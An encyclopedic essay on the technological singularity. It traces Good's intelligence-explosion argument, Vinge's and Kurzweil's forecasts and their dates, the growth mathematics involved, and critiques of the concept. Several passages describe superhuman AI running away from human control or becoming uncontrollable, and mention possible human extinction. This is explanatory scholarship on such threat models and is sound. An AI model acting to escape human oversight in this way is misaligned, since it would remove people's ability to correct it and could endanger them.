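# The technological singularity as the end point of technological development, and the critics of the idea

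## What a technological singularity is

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology driven by greater-than-human intelligence changes faster than people can follow or control. Most writers who use the term have artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, and most describe a feedback loop in which machines become good enough at engineering to design better machines, which design better ones still, until human engineers can no longer keep up. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, warns that people have used the term inconsistently to mean the speed of progress, the feedback loop, or the impossibility of knowing what comes afterwards.

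### Von Neumann's remark

The word "singularity" entered discussion of technology through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on early computers and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir for the American Mathematical Society, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. Ulam wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in the form people knew.

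That sentence is Ulam's only account of the remark, and it is second-hand. Just before it, he quotes von Neumann directly on the future of science, but he puts no quotation marks around the singularity sentence, so the wording may be Ulam's own. He does not date the conversation. The sentence was already in the draft he sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957, with a letter admitting that he had written the draft in haste. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word (letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958).

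The remark also doesn't mention thinking machines. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who did much to make the term popular, thought that von Neumann meant ordinary progress rather than the creation of superhuman minds. It is probably best to read the sentence as an impression two clever people had in conversation. Ulam had a mixed opinion of his friend as a forecaster. Von Neumann had been right about most of the Second World War, but he had also thought another calamity extremely likely almost straight after it.

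### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in his report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that once a machine was "good enough", people could set it to designing a better one, and that at this point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

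Later writers usually quote a longer version, from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. There Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument then runs as follows, with the third and fourth steps, which he left implicit, filled in:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
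2. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it surpasses them at designing machines.
3. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine. A better designer than people could design a better machine than that one.
4. The new machine is a better designer again, and the process repeats.
5. Machine intelligence therefore rises rapidly, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion", and leaves human intelligence far behind.
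6. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus "the last invention that man need ever make".

Good's last step requires the machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition Vinge quotes. Without it, the argument still leads to an intelligence explosion, but gives no reason to think people would benefit.

The passage falls short of a proof, although an article in Gizmodo calls it "a simple and elegant proof". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers restates its core as a chain in which each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines in turn. Such a chain does not have to explode. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, the second 150, the third 175 and the fourth 187.5, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine is better than its designer, but none ever reaches 200. Even if the gains are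 steady, progress slows if each round of design takes twice as long as the previous one. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives the length of a round, called the generation time, a pivotal role in how any such process behaves. Good therefore needs two further assumptions, one about the size of the gains and one about their pace, and the passage defends neither. He seems to have expected the process to level off somewhere, since Good (1962) wrote of a "saturation point" that was not easy to locate.

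Good also wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. The failed forecast doesn't refute his argument, which is only about what would happen if such a machine existed. He was more cautious about the engineering. He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but other machines would design its successors, using principles he declined to guess.

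### Two borrowed images

"Singularity" is a term from other sciences, and it brings two different pictures with it.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity in an equation becomes infinite or undefined. The expression 1/x has one at x = 0. On a graph of growth over time, a singularity appears as a vertical asymptote, a line at a particular date that the curve approaches but never touches. Applied to technology, this means that some measurable quantity, such as computing power or economic output, is heading for infinity by a date that can be calculated. No physical quantity of that kind can become infinite, so the date is best read as a sign that the equation stops describing the world some time before then. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, written by a trained mathematician, objects to the word for this reason, and notes that a simple exponential could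 describe the explosion even if the whole Earth suddenly turned into uranium-235.

The other picture is the black hole, which Eden (2016) explains in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank. At the centre of a black hole is a gravitational singularity, where density and the curvature of space-time become infinite, "or rather meaningless". Around it is the event horizon, a boundary past which gravity is so strong that not even light can escape, so an outside observer cannot see what happens within.

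The centre and the horizon of a black hole each have a technological counterpart. The centre stands for the failure of familiar measures. For example, an examiner could learn very little from giving an IQ test to a mind thousands of times more capable than the people who wrote it. The horizon stands for a change that people could not see beyond beforehand and could not reverse afterwards. Neither idea requires anything to become infinite. A society could cross such a horizon during fairly ordinary growth if machines began to do things that people could not understand.

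Eden holds that the term comes from the black hole and not from mathematics. That may well be true of later authors, but it fits von Neumann badly. Ulam was writing for mathematicians, about a decade before physicists adopted the name "black hole". In the theory of complex functions, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Ulam does not say whether he or von Neumann meant the phrase in that strict sense.

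### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In everyday speech, people say "exponential" when they mean "explosive", but much of the dispute over the mathematical picture depends on the difference. Strictly, exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), gives the example of a bank account that grows by 1% a year. The bank adds 1% of the current balance each year, so the additions get larger while the rate stays the same. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year also grows exponentially, only faster. It reaches 1,024 after ten years and a little over a million after twenty, but it is not infinite at any date.

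In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises with size. A simple case is the formula 10/(10 − t), where t is the number of years since the start. Here are both quantities side by side, rounded to whole numbers:

| Year | Doubling every year | 10/(10 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 |
| 9 | 512 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 955 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 1,017 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | no value |

At year 10 the formula divides by zero. This is a mathematical singularity at a finite date.

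The hyperbolic quantity takes five years to go from 1 to 2, then two and a half years to reach 4, then one and a quarter to reach 8. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the infinite series 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … adds up to exactly 10, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. If x is the current size of the quantity, it grows at a rate of x/10 per year, which is 10% when x is 1, 100% when x is 10, and 1,000% when x is 100. Past the asymptote, the formula gives negative numbers (−10 at year 11), which are meaningless for computing power or output.

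The table also shows why looking for a singularity in past data can mislead. For nearly the whole decade, the hyperbolic quantity is much smaller than the doubling quantity. It overtakes the doubling quantity less than four days before the end.

An exponential curve, by contrast, has no special date. A quantity that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in any ten-year period, and relative to its current height, the curve is equally steep at every point. A forecaster who argues from exponential trends, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil does, must therefore get a date for the singularity from something other than the curve's shape, such as the year in which computers pass some threshold of ability.

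Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching a vertical asymptote. The formula 2 to the power t² gives 2 at year 1, 16 at year 2 and 512 at year 3. Its growth rate rises without limit, but its value is finite at every date. Ord considers this class of growth important and neglected.

### Three terms for machine intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can, while narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess. The line between them may never be sharp. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) expects that without effective regulation, a gradual and messy series of improvements will blur it.

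A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, as Good's ultraintelligent machine would. AGI is not superintelligent by definition, so a reader can accept the case for AGI without accepting the case for superintelligence. *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) argues for the two separately. It claims that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that vastly superhuman AI would then probably follow.

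The supposed link between them is recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which in turn do the same. The process can begin well below human level, since a system can save its engineers some work without surpassing them, and it can also be slow. An "intelligence explosion" occurs when it produces a rapid rise in intelligence. Chalmers treats "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as synonyms. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) treats the singularity as the result of the explosion, a fundamental discontinuity in human history. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses "singularity" more broadly, for any scenario in which technological advances virtually explode, and mentions algorithms that create ever higher intelligences as the most popular one.

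### The singularity as a last stage

Some writers also see the singularity as the last stage in the evolution of technology. In their account, tools at first extended human limbs, senses and minds, and would eventually develop themselves. Good's phrase about a last invention already hints at this view, as does Vinge's comment that an ultraintelligent machine would be no more humankind's "tool" than people are the tools of rabbits.

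People argue for and against the singularity on very unequal grounds. Philosophers examine whether the term has a stable meaning, and philosophers of technology dispute whether tools were ever extensions of the people who use them. This conceptual work can expose confusion but cannot predict when a singularity would happen. Other researchers fit curves to historical data, which can establish that growth sped up in the past but not whether it will keep speeding up. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reviews mathematical models that range from conceptual sketches to detailed models of economic growth. Their conclusions depend on whether their assumptions hold in the real world. The newest evidence dates from 2026 and consists of measurements of what AI systems contribute to AI research and claims by company heads that the singularity has begun. These company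 heads have a commercial interest in the question.

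## What Vinge and Kurzweil each claimed

Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil both forecast a singularity in the first half of the twenty-first century. Vinge expected greater-than-human minds to take control of progress from people, whereas Kurzweil expects people to keep up by merging with their machines.

### Vinge's column and essay

Vinge came to the idea through fiction. In the 1960s the magazine editor John W. Campbell rejected his story about a person of superhuman intelligence, and told him that nobody else could write it either. In January 1983 Vinge applied this difficulty to history in a column for the magazine *Omni*, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The SF Dictionary entry *Singularity* quotes the central passage, in which Vinge wrote that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own,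 and that history will then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He believed that this already troubled science-fiction writers, who could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future.

Vinge's comparison to a black hole is about the limits of understanding and doesn't involve a growth curve. The Long Now Foundation, which credits Vinge with applying the metaphor to human events, quotes Stephen Hawking's remark that the laws of science and the ability to predict would break down at a singularity. Vinge also built a novel, *Across Realtime*, around the idea. The rest of humanity vanishes while its characters are cut off from the flow of time, and the mystery is what happened to everybody.

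Vinge argued the case at length in March 1993, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In the original text, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he began with two forecasts. Within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He saw four routes:

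- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Having several routes made Vinge more confident, since any one of them would be enough. But a stall in computer hardware would set back all four. Vinge noted that the first three depend on better hardware, and in his 2003 annotations to the essay he added that the biological route does too, indirectly.

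Vinge called the routes through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification". He thought them very likely easier than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in human beings. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test. He had hoped that this approach would also be safer, but he ended up unsure, because amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite" whose members would still have an evolved animal's habit of treating competition as deadly.

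Vinge compared the scale of the change to the arrival of human thought. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test every variation in the real world. People can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials at much higher speeds would be as far from people as people are from other animals. Vinge therefore called the singularity "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

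Vinge's comparison with natural selection rests on a single precedent. He noticed a further difficulty, which is that speed alone may not be enough. A dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at one human insight. He called mere speed "weak superhumanity" and something beyond it "strong superhumanity", and admitted that the strong kind was hard to describe. The comparison is mostly about speed, but the claim that people could not understand the result depends on strong superhumanity.

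### The argument in steps

Vinge did not write the essay as a formal argument, but its structure is roughly this:

1. Computer hardware will go on improving at the steady pace of recent decades, until it matches the human brain.
2. If people can create the equivalent of a human mind in a machine, or amplify their own minds far enough, something more intelligent will follow shortly.
3. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so no law or custom will stop the work.
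4. Greater-than-human intelligence will therefore appear, probably between 2005 and 2030.
5. Such intelligence will speed up progress, including progress towards still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale.
6. Intelligence will therefore run away from human control.
7. The models people use to understand the world will not cover a world driven by such minds.
8. People must therefore discard those models, and the human era ends.

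Vinge supported the first step with the hardware trend and some expert opinion. In August 1992 the computer maker Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. A minority of participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own range. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case computers might be ten billion times too weak. Closing that gap would take only about 33 doublings, or several decades of steady growth. Vinge worried that growth would not stay steady, because people might fail to automate the design work needed for further hardware improvements.

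In the third step, Vinge claimed only that if the singularity "can happen, it will", which leaves open whether it can. His reason is competition, and the only ban on thinking machines he mentions comes from fiction.

The fifth step is Good's feedback loop, and it has the same gaps, since Vinge does not say how large the gains would be. He says the rounds would get shorter, but his only reason is that there "seems no reason why" they would not. He calls the result "an exponential runaway", but growth would be faster than exponential if the rounds got shorter while the percentage gains stayed the same.

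### Hard takeoffs, soft takeoffs and none at all

In 1993 Vinge thought that the change might come "in the blink of an eye". Ten years later he distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, in which it takes decades, perhaps more than a century. In the slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) put a hard takeoff at perhaps less than 100 hours and a soft one at "years", with room for debate about when the soft one began and ended. He listed Kurzweil's book among the soft scenarios.

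Vinge thought people could plan for a soft takeoff and experiment thoughtfully during it, but a hard takeoff would be more like an avalanche. The worst version he could imagine came out of an arms race between two states, with decades of espionage compressed into the last few hours of the race.

A soft takeoff fits awkwardly with Vinge's 1993 account of the singularity, because people would have time to revise their models during a transition that lasted a century. Vinge could still call it a singularity, since he wrote that superhumanity was "the essence" of one. But elsewhere in the essay he identifies the essence as the "intellectual runaway", which describes a slow transition much less well.

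He also took seriously the possibility that no takeoff would come. In 1993 he cited Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against thinking machines, and described a future in which hardware performance levels off, a golden age that would also be "an end of progress". In 2003 he wrote that he had missed the strongest argument, which was that even with powerful enough hardware, programmers might never manage to organise the parts into a superhuman mind.

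Vinge half-seriously proposed a law that the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If hardware goes from a thousand units to a million and then to a billion, the software goes from 3 to 6 to 9 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Each thousandfold gain in hardware adds the same improvement, so exponential growth in computing power would produce only linear growth in what computers can do.

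In the 2005 talk he listed symptoms of this kind of failure:

- Large software projects fail.
- Demand for hardware falls behind Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.
- Software is too poor to support radical research on new hardware.

He also allowed for a catastrophe that would end technical progress first. His conclusion was that the singularity was "not at all a sure thing" but was the most likely scenario that did not involve a catastrophe. In 2007 he gave a whole talk under the title *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

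### Predicting an event that nobody can see past

Vinge is open to the objection that nobody can predict the singularity if it is a point beyond which prediction fails. He wrote that science-fiction writers' most careful extrapolations now ended in "the unknowable", but then discussed human extinction and minds that copy and merge parts of themselves.

Part of the objection rests on confusing the singularity with what follows it. A driver who sees a bank of fog ahead can estimate when the car will reach it without knowing what is inside. A forecast of when computers will match the brain likewise uses data from before the singularity. The forecast may be bad, as any extrapolation can be, but it is not self-contradictory.

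The aftermath of the singularity is harder to predict. Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, replies that general features can be predictable when details are not. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, yet the laws of thermodynamics reliably predict the properties of the gas as a whole. He thinks information technology works the same way. Nobody can say which company or technical standard will win, but the overall capability of the technology follows a smooth curve. John Smart, who studies accelerating change, makes a similar point in Tucker's *The Singularity and Human Destiny*, a 2006 feature in *The Futurist*. He holds that many trends in computing are predictable even though nobody knows how engineers will sustain them.

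This is a fair defence of forecasts about the approach to a singularity, but a much weaker defence of forecasts about what follows. The gas laws work because a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, none of which has plans, and because physicists have tested the laws on real gases. The computer industry is at least a little like that, with many firms and a long record of prices. But after a singularity, a few superhuman minds might decide most of what happens, and nobody has a record of how such minds behave.

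Chess is a better comparison. A beginner who plays a champion can be sure of losing without being able to predict the champion's moves. But the beginner can be sure only because they know the champion wants to win. If people did not know what a superhuman mind wanted, they could not predict the outcome of its actions either.

So the objection defeats the strongest version of Vinge's claim. If nothing can be known about the aftermath, he had no grounds for saying that the human era would end. In 2005 he made the milder claim that what comes beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", which allows some knowledge and involves no contradiction. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, calls it "difficult, although not impossible" to look past the event horizon, so by 2005 the two men differed mainly in degree.

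### Kurzweil's definition

Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period, rather than a moment, in which technological change is so rapid and its impact so deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. The definition does not mention superhuman intelligence, although machine intelligence is central to his explanation. He attributes the singularity to the law of accelerating returns, his claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage's products help to create the next.

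Kurzweil says there is no mathematical singularity. He writes that growth will look almost vertical to people today, but that the rates will stay finite, with "no discontinuity, no rupture". He repeats this in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), where he calls the word a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend such a radical shift with their present intelligence.

In 2005 Kurzweil also claimed that information technologies show "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of growth itself grows exponentially. Such growth, for example 2 to the power 2ᵗ, eventually outpaces any ordinary exponential but is still finite in every year. Critics' objection that nothing physical can become infinite therefore does not apply to his claim.

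Kurzweil is less careful about what he calls the "knee of the curve", when an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. In 2005 he wrote that technology was beginning to reach it, and in 2024 that the world had entered the steepening part in the early 2020s. But an exponential curve has no knee, because where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. A chart that ends in the present therefore always seems to bend just before it ends.

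### Six epochs and a merger

Kurzweil places the singularity in a history of the universe with six epochs. Each one uses the previous epoch's way of handling information to create the next:

1. **Physics and chemistry.** Atoms and molecules hold information in their structure.
2. **Biology.** DNA stores the instructions for living things.
3. **Brains.** Animals store and process information in patterns of neurons.
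4. **Technology.** People put information into hardware and software designs.
5. **Merger.** Human intelligence combines with the technology it created.
6. **The universe wakes up.** Intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter for computation.

Kurzweil claimed that the singularity begins with the fifth epoch. In 2024 he said that humanity was still in the fourth, and that the fifth would begin when a machine passed the Turing test, in which judges question a machine and several people by text and try to tell which is the machine.

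Four of these epochs describe the past and two are forecasts. A reader can agree that biology produced brains and brains produced computers, but still need a separate reason to expect a merger. The scheme also gives no dates.

Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines because biological intelligence is more or less fixed while machine intelligence keeps growing, so people will want to add machine intelligence to their own. In 2005 he described "nanobots", robots about the size of blood cells, that would interact with neurons from inside the brain's capillaries. By 2024 he was predicting that brain–computer interfaces would connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in higher thought, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. He writes that this will let people enhance their own thinking "quickly enough to adapt". Only unenhanced people would fall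 behind, so if a singularity means change faster than people can follow, the one Kurzweil describes would be a singularity only for them.

Kurzweil concludes that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological". His own growth rates make this harder to defend. If the artificial part of a mind starts out equal to the brain and doubles every year, the brain supplies about a thousandth of the total after ten years and about a millionth after twenty. Whether such a combination still extends a person is disputed, and Vinge was doubtful. In the Wired interview *Singular Visionary*, he said that a creature a million or a billion times bigger would resemble the original person about as much as a person resembles a zygote. He added that this was beginning to sound like death, and the interviewer answered that it sounded like birth.

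J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher who replied to Kurzweil in Tucker's feature, thought Kurzweil "finesses" the danger of runaway AI. AI modeled on human brains may inherit human morals and values, but Hall thought it all too likely that engineers would find a shortcut to powerful AI that skipped this safeguard.

### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

Kurzweil predicted human-level AI, as measured by the Turing test, for 2029. In 2005 he based this date on separate estimates for hardware and software. He estimated that matching all the regions of a human brain would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and noted that some estimates were a hundred times lower. The best supercomputers at the time performed 10¹⁴. He expected them to reach 10¹⁶ around 2010, and $1,000 to buy that much computing by 2020.

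Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. Researchers already had models of a couple of dozen of its several hundred regions, and by his account the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year. He called it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s.

Kurzweil dates the singularity itself to 2045 because he expects the nonbiological intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. In his article for Tucker's feature, he estimated that all human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. If "powerful" refers to calculations, the machines built in 2045 would have to perform about 10³⁵ per second.

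Kurzweil's figure for 2020 is 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000. If that doubled every year, $1,000 would buy about 3 × 10²³ calculations per second by 2045, and 10³⁵ would cost about $300 trillion, more than twice what the world economy now produces in a year. His date therefore requires growth faster than a doubling every year, which his double exponential provides. With a doubling every sixteen months, the pace he reports in his 2024 book, the cost would be about 75 times higher.

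The date depends even more on the choice of threshold than on the arithmetic. The curve singles out no date, so Kurzweil has to pick a level, and it is not obvious why that level should be a billion. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* makes the same objection, and adds that it is unclear why the events he predicts for the early 2030s would not already cause a profound and disruptive transformation. With a doubling every year, a thousandfold change in the threshold moves the date by ten years. A threshold of a million would put the singularity in about 2035, and a trillion would put it in about 2055.

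Kurzweil has changed the threshold without changing the date. In remarks quoted in Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, he said that in 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. This could be the same as his earlier claim if everyone shares the new intelligence equally. But in 2024 he wrote that people would extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045, which may be hundreds of times less. The 2045 date is probably best treated as a round estimate of when AI will have changed everything, rather than the result of a calculation.

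### The two versions side by side

| | Vinge | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Minds greater than human ones, by any of four routes | Exponential progress in information technology, leading to a merger |
| Speed | From under 100 hours to more than a century | A build-up over decades, finite at every date |
| Predictability | Much less predictable afterwards than before | Details unpredictable, broad trends predictable |
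| Place of humans | No longer at centre stage; possibly extinct, possibly amplified | Merged with machines; machines look after the unenhanced |
| What comes after | An era too different for present ideas of good and evil | Intelligence spreads through the universe |
| Dates | Between 2005 and 2030 | Human-level AI in 2029, singularity in 2045 |

Most of the gap of about fifteen years between the two dates comes from the definitions. Vinge's singularity arrives with greater-than-human intelligence. Kurzweil expects an AI that can pass the Turing test in 2029, and he expects it to have abilities far beyond the best humans in most fields. By Vinge's standard, that is close to a forecast of the singularity. Kurzweil allows another sixteen years for the merger, which Vinge's account does not require.

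Their views on danger are also closer than they appear in the table. Vinge thought the aftermath could be "pretty bad", with physical extinction one possibility. Kurzweil is an optimist who expects superhuman machines to seem like devoted servants to people who stay as they are. But he also wrote in 2006 that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled", and in 2024 that human survival is in question if people fail to meet the challenges of these technologies.

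### How the dates stand in December 2026

The thirty years in Vinge's forecast ended in March 2023. In his abstract, he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist by then, which is hard to judge because there is no agreed test for having the means. In the body of the essay, he predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would actually be created within the thirty years, and it was not. He also wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and in 2003 he still thought this range reasonable. It did not arrive before 2005, and four years remain until 2030. The human era has not ended, although some heads of AI companies now claim that the singularity has begun.

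Kurzweil's main dates are still three and nineteen years away, but several of his intermediate forecasts can now be checked. Raw computing power has passed his estimate for the brain. He puts a Google cloud system in 2023 at about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 2,600 times his figure for one brain. The price of computing has fallen more slowly than he expected. In 2005 he wrote that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every year, which would be a millionfold gain in twenty years. In 2024 he reported that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing as when *The Singularity Is Near* came out. At the pace he reported, the gain over twenty years would be roughly 33,000-fold, and his inflation adjustment to the later figure explains only a little of the difference. He nevertheless wrote that the world had "kept on schedule".

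Kurzweil's software forecast included an effective model of the whole human brain by about now, which nobody has produced. AI advanced anyway, through neural networks trained on very large amounts of data. Hall had predicted something like this in 2006, when he wrote that AI would arrive well before anyone could scan brains neuron by neuron. Forecasters have meanwhile moved towards Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI. By his account, the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus matched that date in May 2022 and has since been as early as 2026. Kurzweil deserves credit for holding to 2029 when most experts expected a much longer wait. But if human-level AI does arrive on time, it would do little to confirm his method, because the AI will have been developed in a different way from the one he assumed when he worked out the date.

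Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity depends on human brains merging with computers, as well as on AI. In 2005 he expected the nanotechnology for linking brains to computers to mature in the 2020s. In 2024 he described it as still maturing in the 2030s, about ten years later than he had expected, but he kept the 2045 date.

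## Whether the concept is well defined

Vinge and Kurzweil use "singularity" for rather different events, and other writers use it for still others. Some critics conclude that the word has no stable meaning, so nobody could tell whether a singularity had occurred. Their objection combines four complaints: that the word covers incompatible claims, that its users name nothing observable, that they treat intelligence as a single scale, and that the event depends on who observes it. Each complaint is partly right, but some weaken the concept more than others.

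### Nine meanings

Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature:

- Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it.
- Self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of still better technology.
- Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop.
- Superintelligence: minds greater than human ones appear.
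- Prediction horizon: the future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge.
- Phase transition: a new form of organisation takes over, for example when machine minds succeed humanity.
- Complexity disaster: growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and more instability, until a crisis changes how the system works.
- Inflexion point: growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up and begins to slow down.
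- Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in a finite time.

Few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible, but Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" makes readers assume infinite progress is meant, and that they then ignore the whole subject as unphysical. He finds three main groups among the meanings he lists: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Authors also disagree about whether the change would start with one small group or spread across the whole economy, and whether it would take hours or centuries. Many authors combine several meanings without saying so, as Vinge does in his 1993 essay, according to Sandberg.

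Several of these meanings are compatible. For instance, an intelligence explosion would produce superintelligence. The inflexion point is hard to reconcile with the other meanings, because it implies that life gets calmer after the singularity.

### Which claims conflict

Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk who belongs to the intelligence-explosion camp himself, sorted the discussion into three schools. He gave each a modest "core" claim and a "strong" one:

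| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so people expect too little of it | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than people will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict what such minds will do without being as smart as they are |
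| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges until it meets physical limits |

Yudkowsky holds that the core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. His example is a forecaster who uses Moore's law to describe the computers of 2099. As an illustration, if human-level AI arrives in 2029 and computing power keeps doubling every two years, it will double 35 times by 2099, making computers about 34 billion times as powerful as in 2029.

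Anyone who accepts the strong event-horizon claim must reject this forecast, because it requires guessing, seventy years ahead, the decisions of the superhuman minds that will be designing the computers by then. Steady exponential change can be forecast because its growth rate stays constant, but current rates can't be used to predict what happens beyond an event horizon.

A believer in the strong intelligence explosion objects instead that the forecast is far too slow. Hutter quotes an earlier argument of Yudkowsky's in which AI systems take over the research on faster computers. After two years, their speed doubles. They can then do two years' work in one, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. If physics allowed it, all 35 doublings would be over in less than four years. Computers in 2033 would then be 34 billion times as powerful as in 2029, rather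 than four times as powerful, as the original forecast implies.

The event horizon and the intelligence explosion also conflict, though less obviously. Anyone who claims that intelligence will keep rising until it meets physical limits is predicting that superhuman minds will keep working on better minds. Nobody can make that prediction if the behaviour of superhuman minds cannot be predicted at all.

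The first complaint is correct about anyone who holds all the strong claims at once, but it is a weak objection to someone who holds only one of them and says which. A person can also use trends to forecast when smarter minds will arrive and decline to forecast what happens afterward. Vinge reached roughly this position when he settled for describing the future as less predictable rather than unknowable.

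The more serious problem with the confusion is that people treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. Sandberg points out that historical data on the rate of change can bear on a singularity only if the singularity comes from a large process that is already under way. Such data probably cannot support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. For example, a chart of falling computer prices is evidence about accelerating change, but not about whether machines will redesign themselves.

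Eden also notes an ambiguity about who becomes superintelligent. It could be machines, which may be among the greatest threats to human existence, or people, who merge with technology and overcome disease, ageing and hunger. Writers who don't say which they mean can disagree about whether to fear the singularity when they are discussing different events.

### Whether there is anything to measure

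The second complaint is that nobody names a quantity we could use to tell whether a singularity had happened. That complaint is unfair to Kurzweil, who names computation per dollar and gives a date. AI Impacts reconstructs his argument from the premise that $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s.

Kurzweil's price curve tracks computation per dollar, but his definition of the singularity concerns an irreversible change in human life. An observer could confirm every point on the curve and still deny that such a change had occurred. AI Impacts calls the link between the two a "guess".

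The economist Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in a finite time. Whether the weak kind has occurred can depend on how human intelligence is measured. The estimates he cites for the brain's computing power run from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second, with a median of 10¹⁹. The supercomputer Summit managed about 10¹⁷, which is above the lowest estimate but below the median.

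Kendiukhov assumes that computing power doubles every eighteen months, so a tenfold gain takes about five years. Counting from 2020, supercomputers would pass the median estimate of the brain's computing power in about 2030 and the highest in about 2060. They would have passed the lowest in about 2002, but nobody noticed a singularity then. All three dates assume the same growth rate and differ only in the estimate used for the brain.

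Kendiukhov prefers the strong definition because a quantity that goes to infinity passes every threshold, so nobody needs to agree on one. However, he accepts that no real AI can reach infinity, which means the singularity as he defines it will never happen. People could still observe the approach to it. He suggests watching for growth that curves upwards on a logarithmic chart, where exponential growth is a straight line. This test is weak because growth can be faster than exponential without heading for a vertical asymptote.

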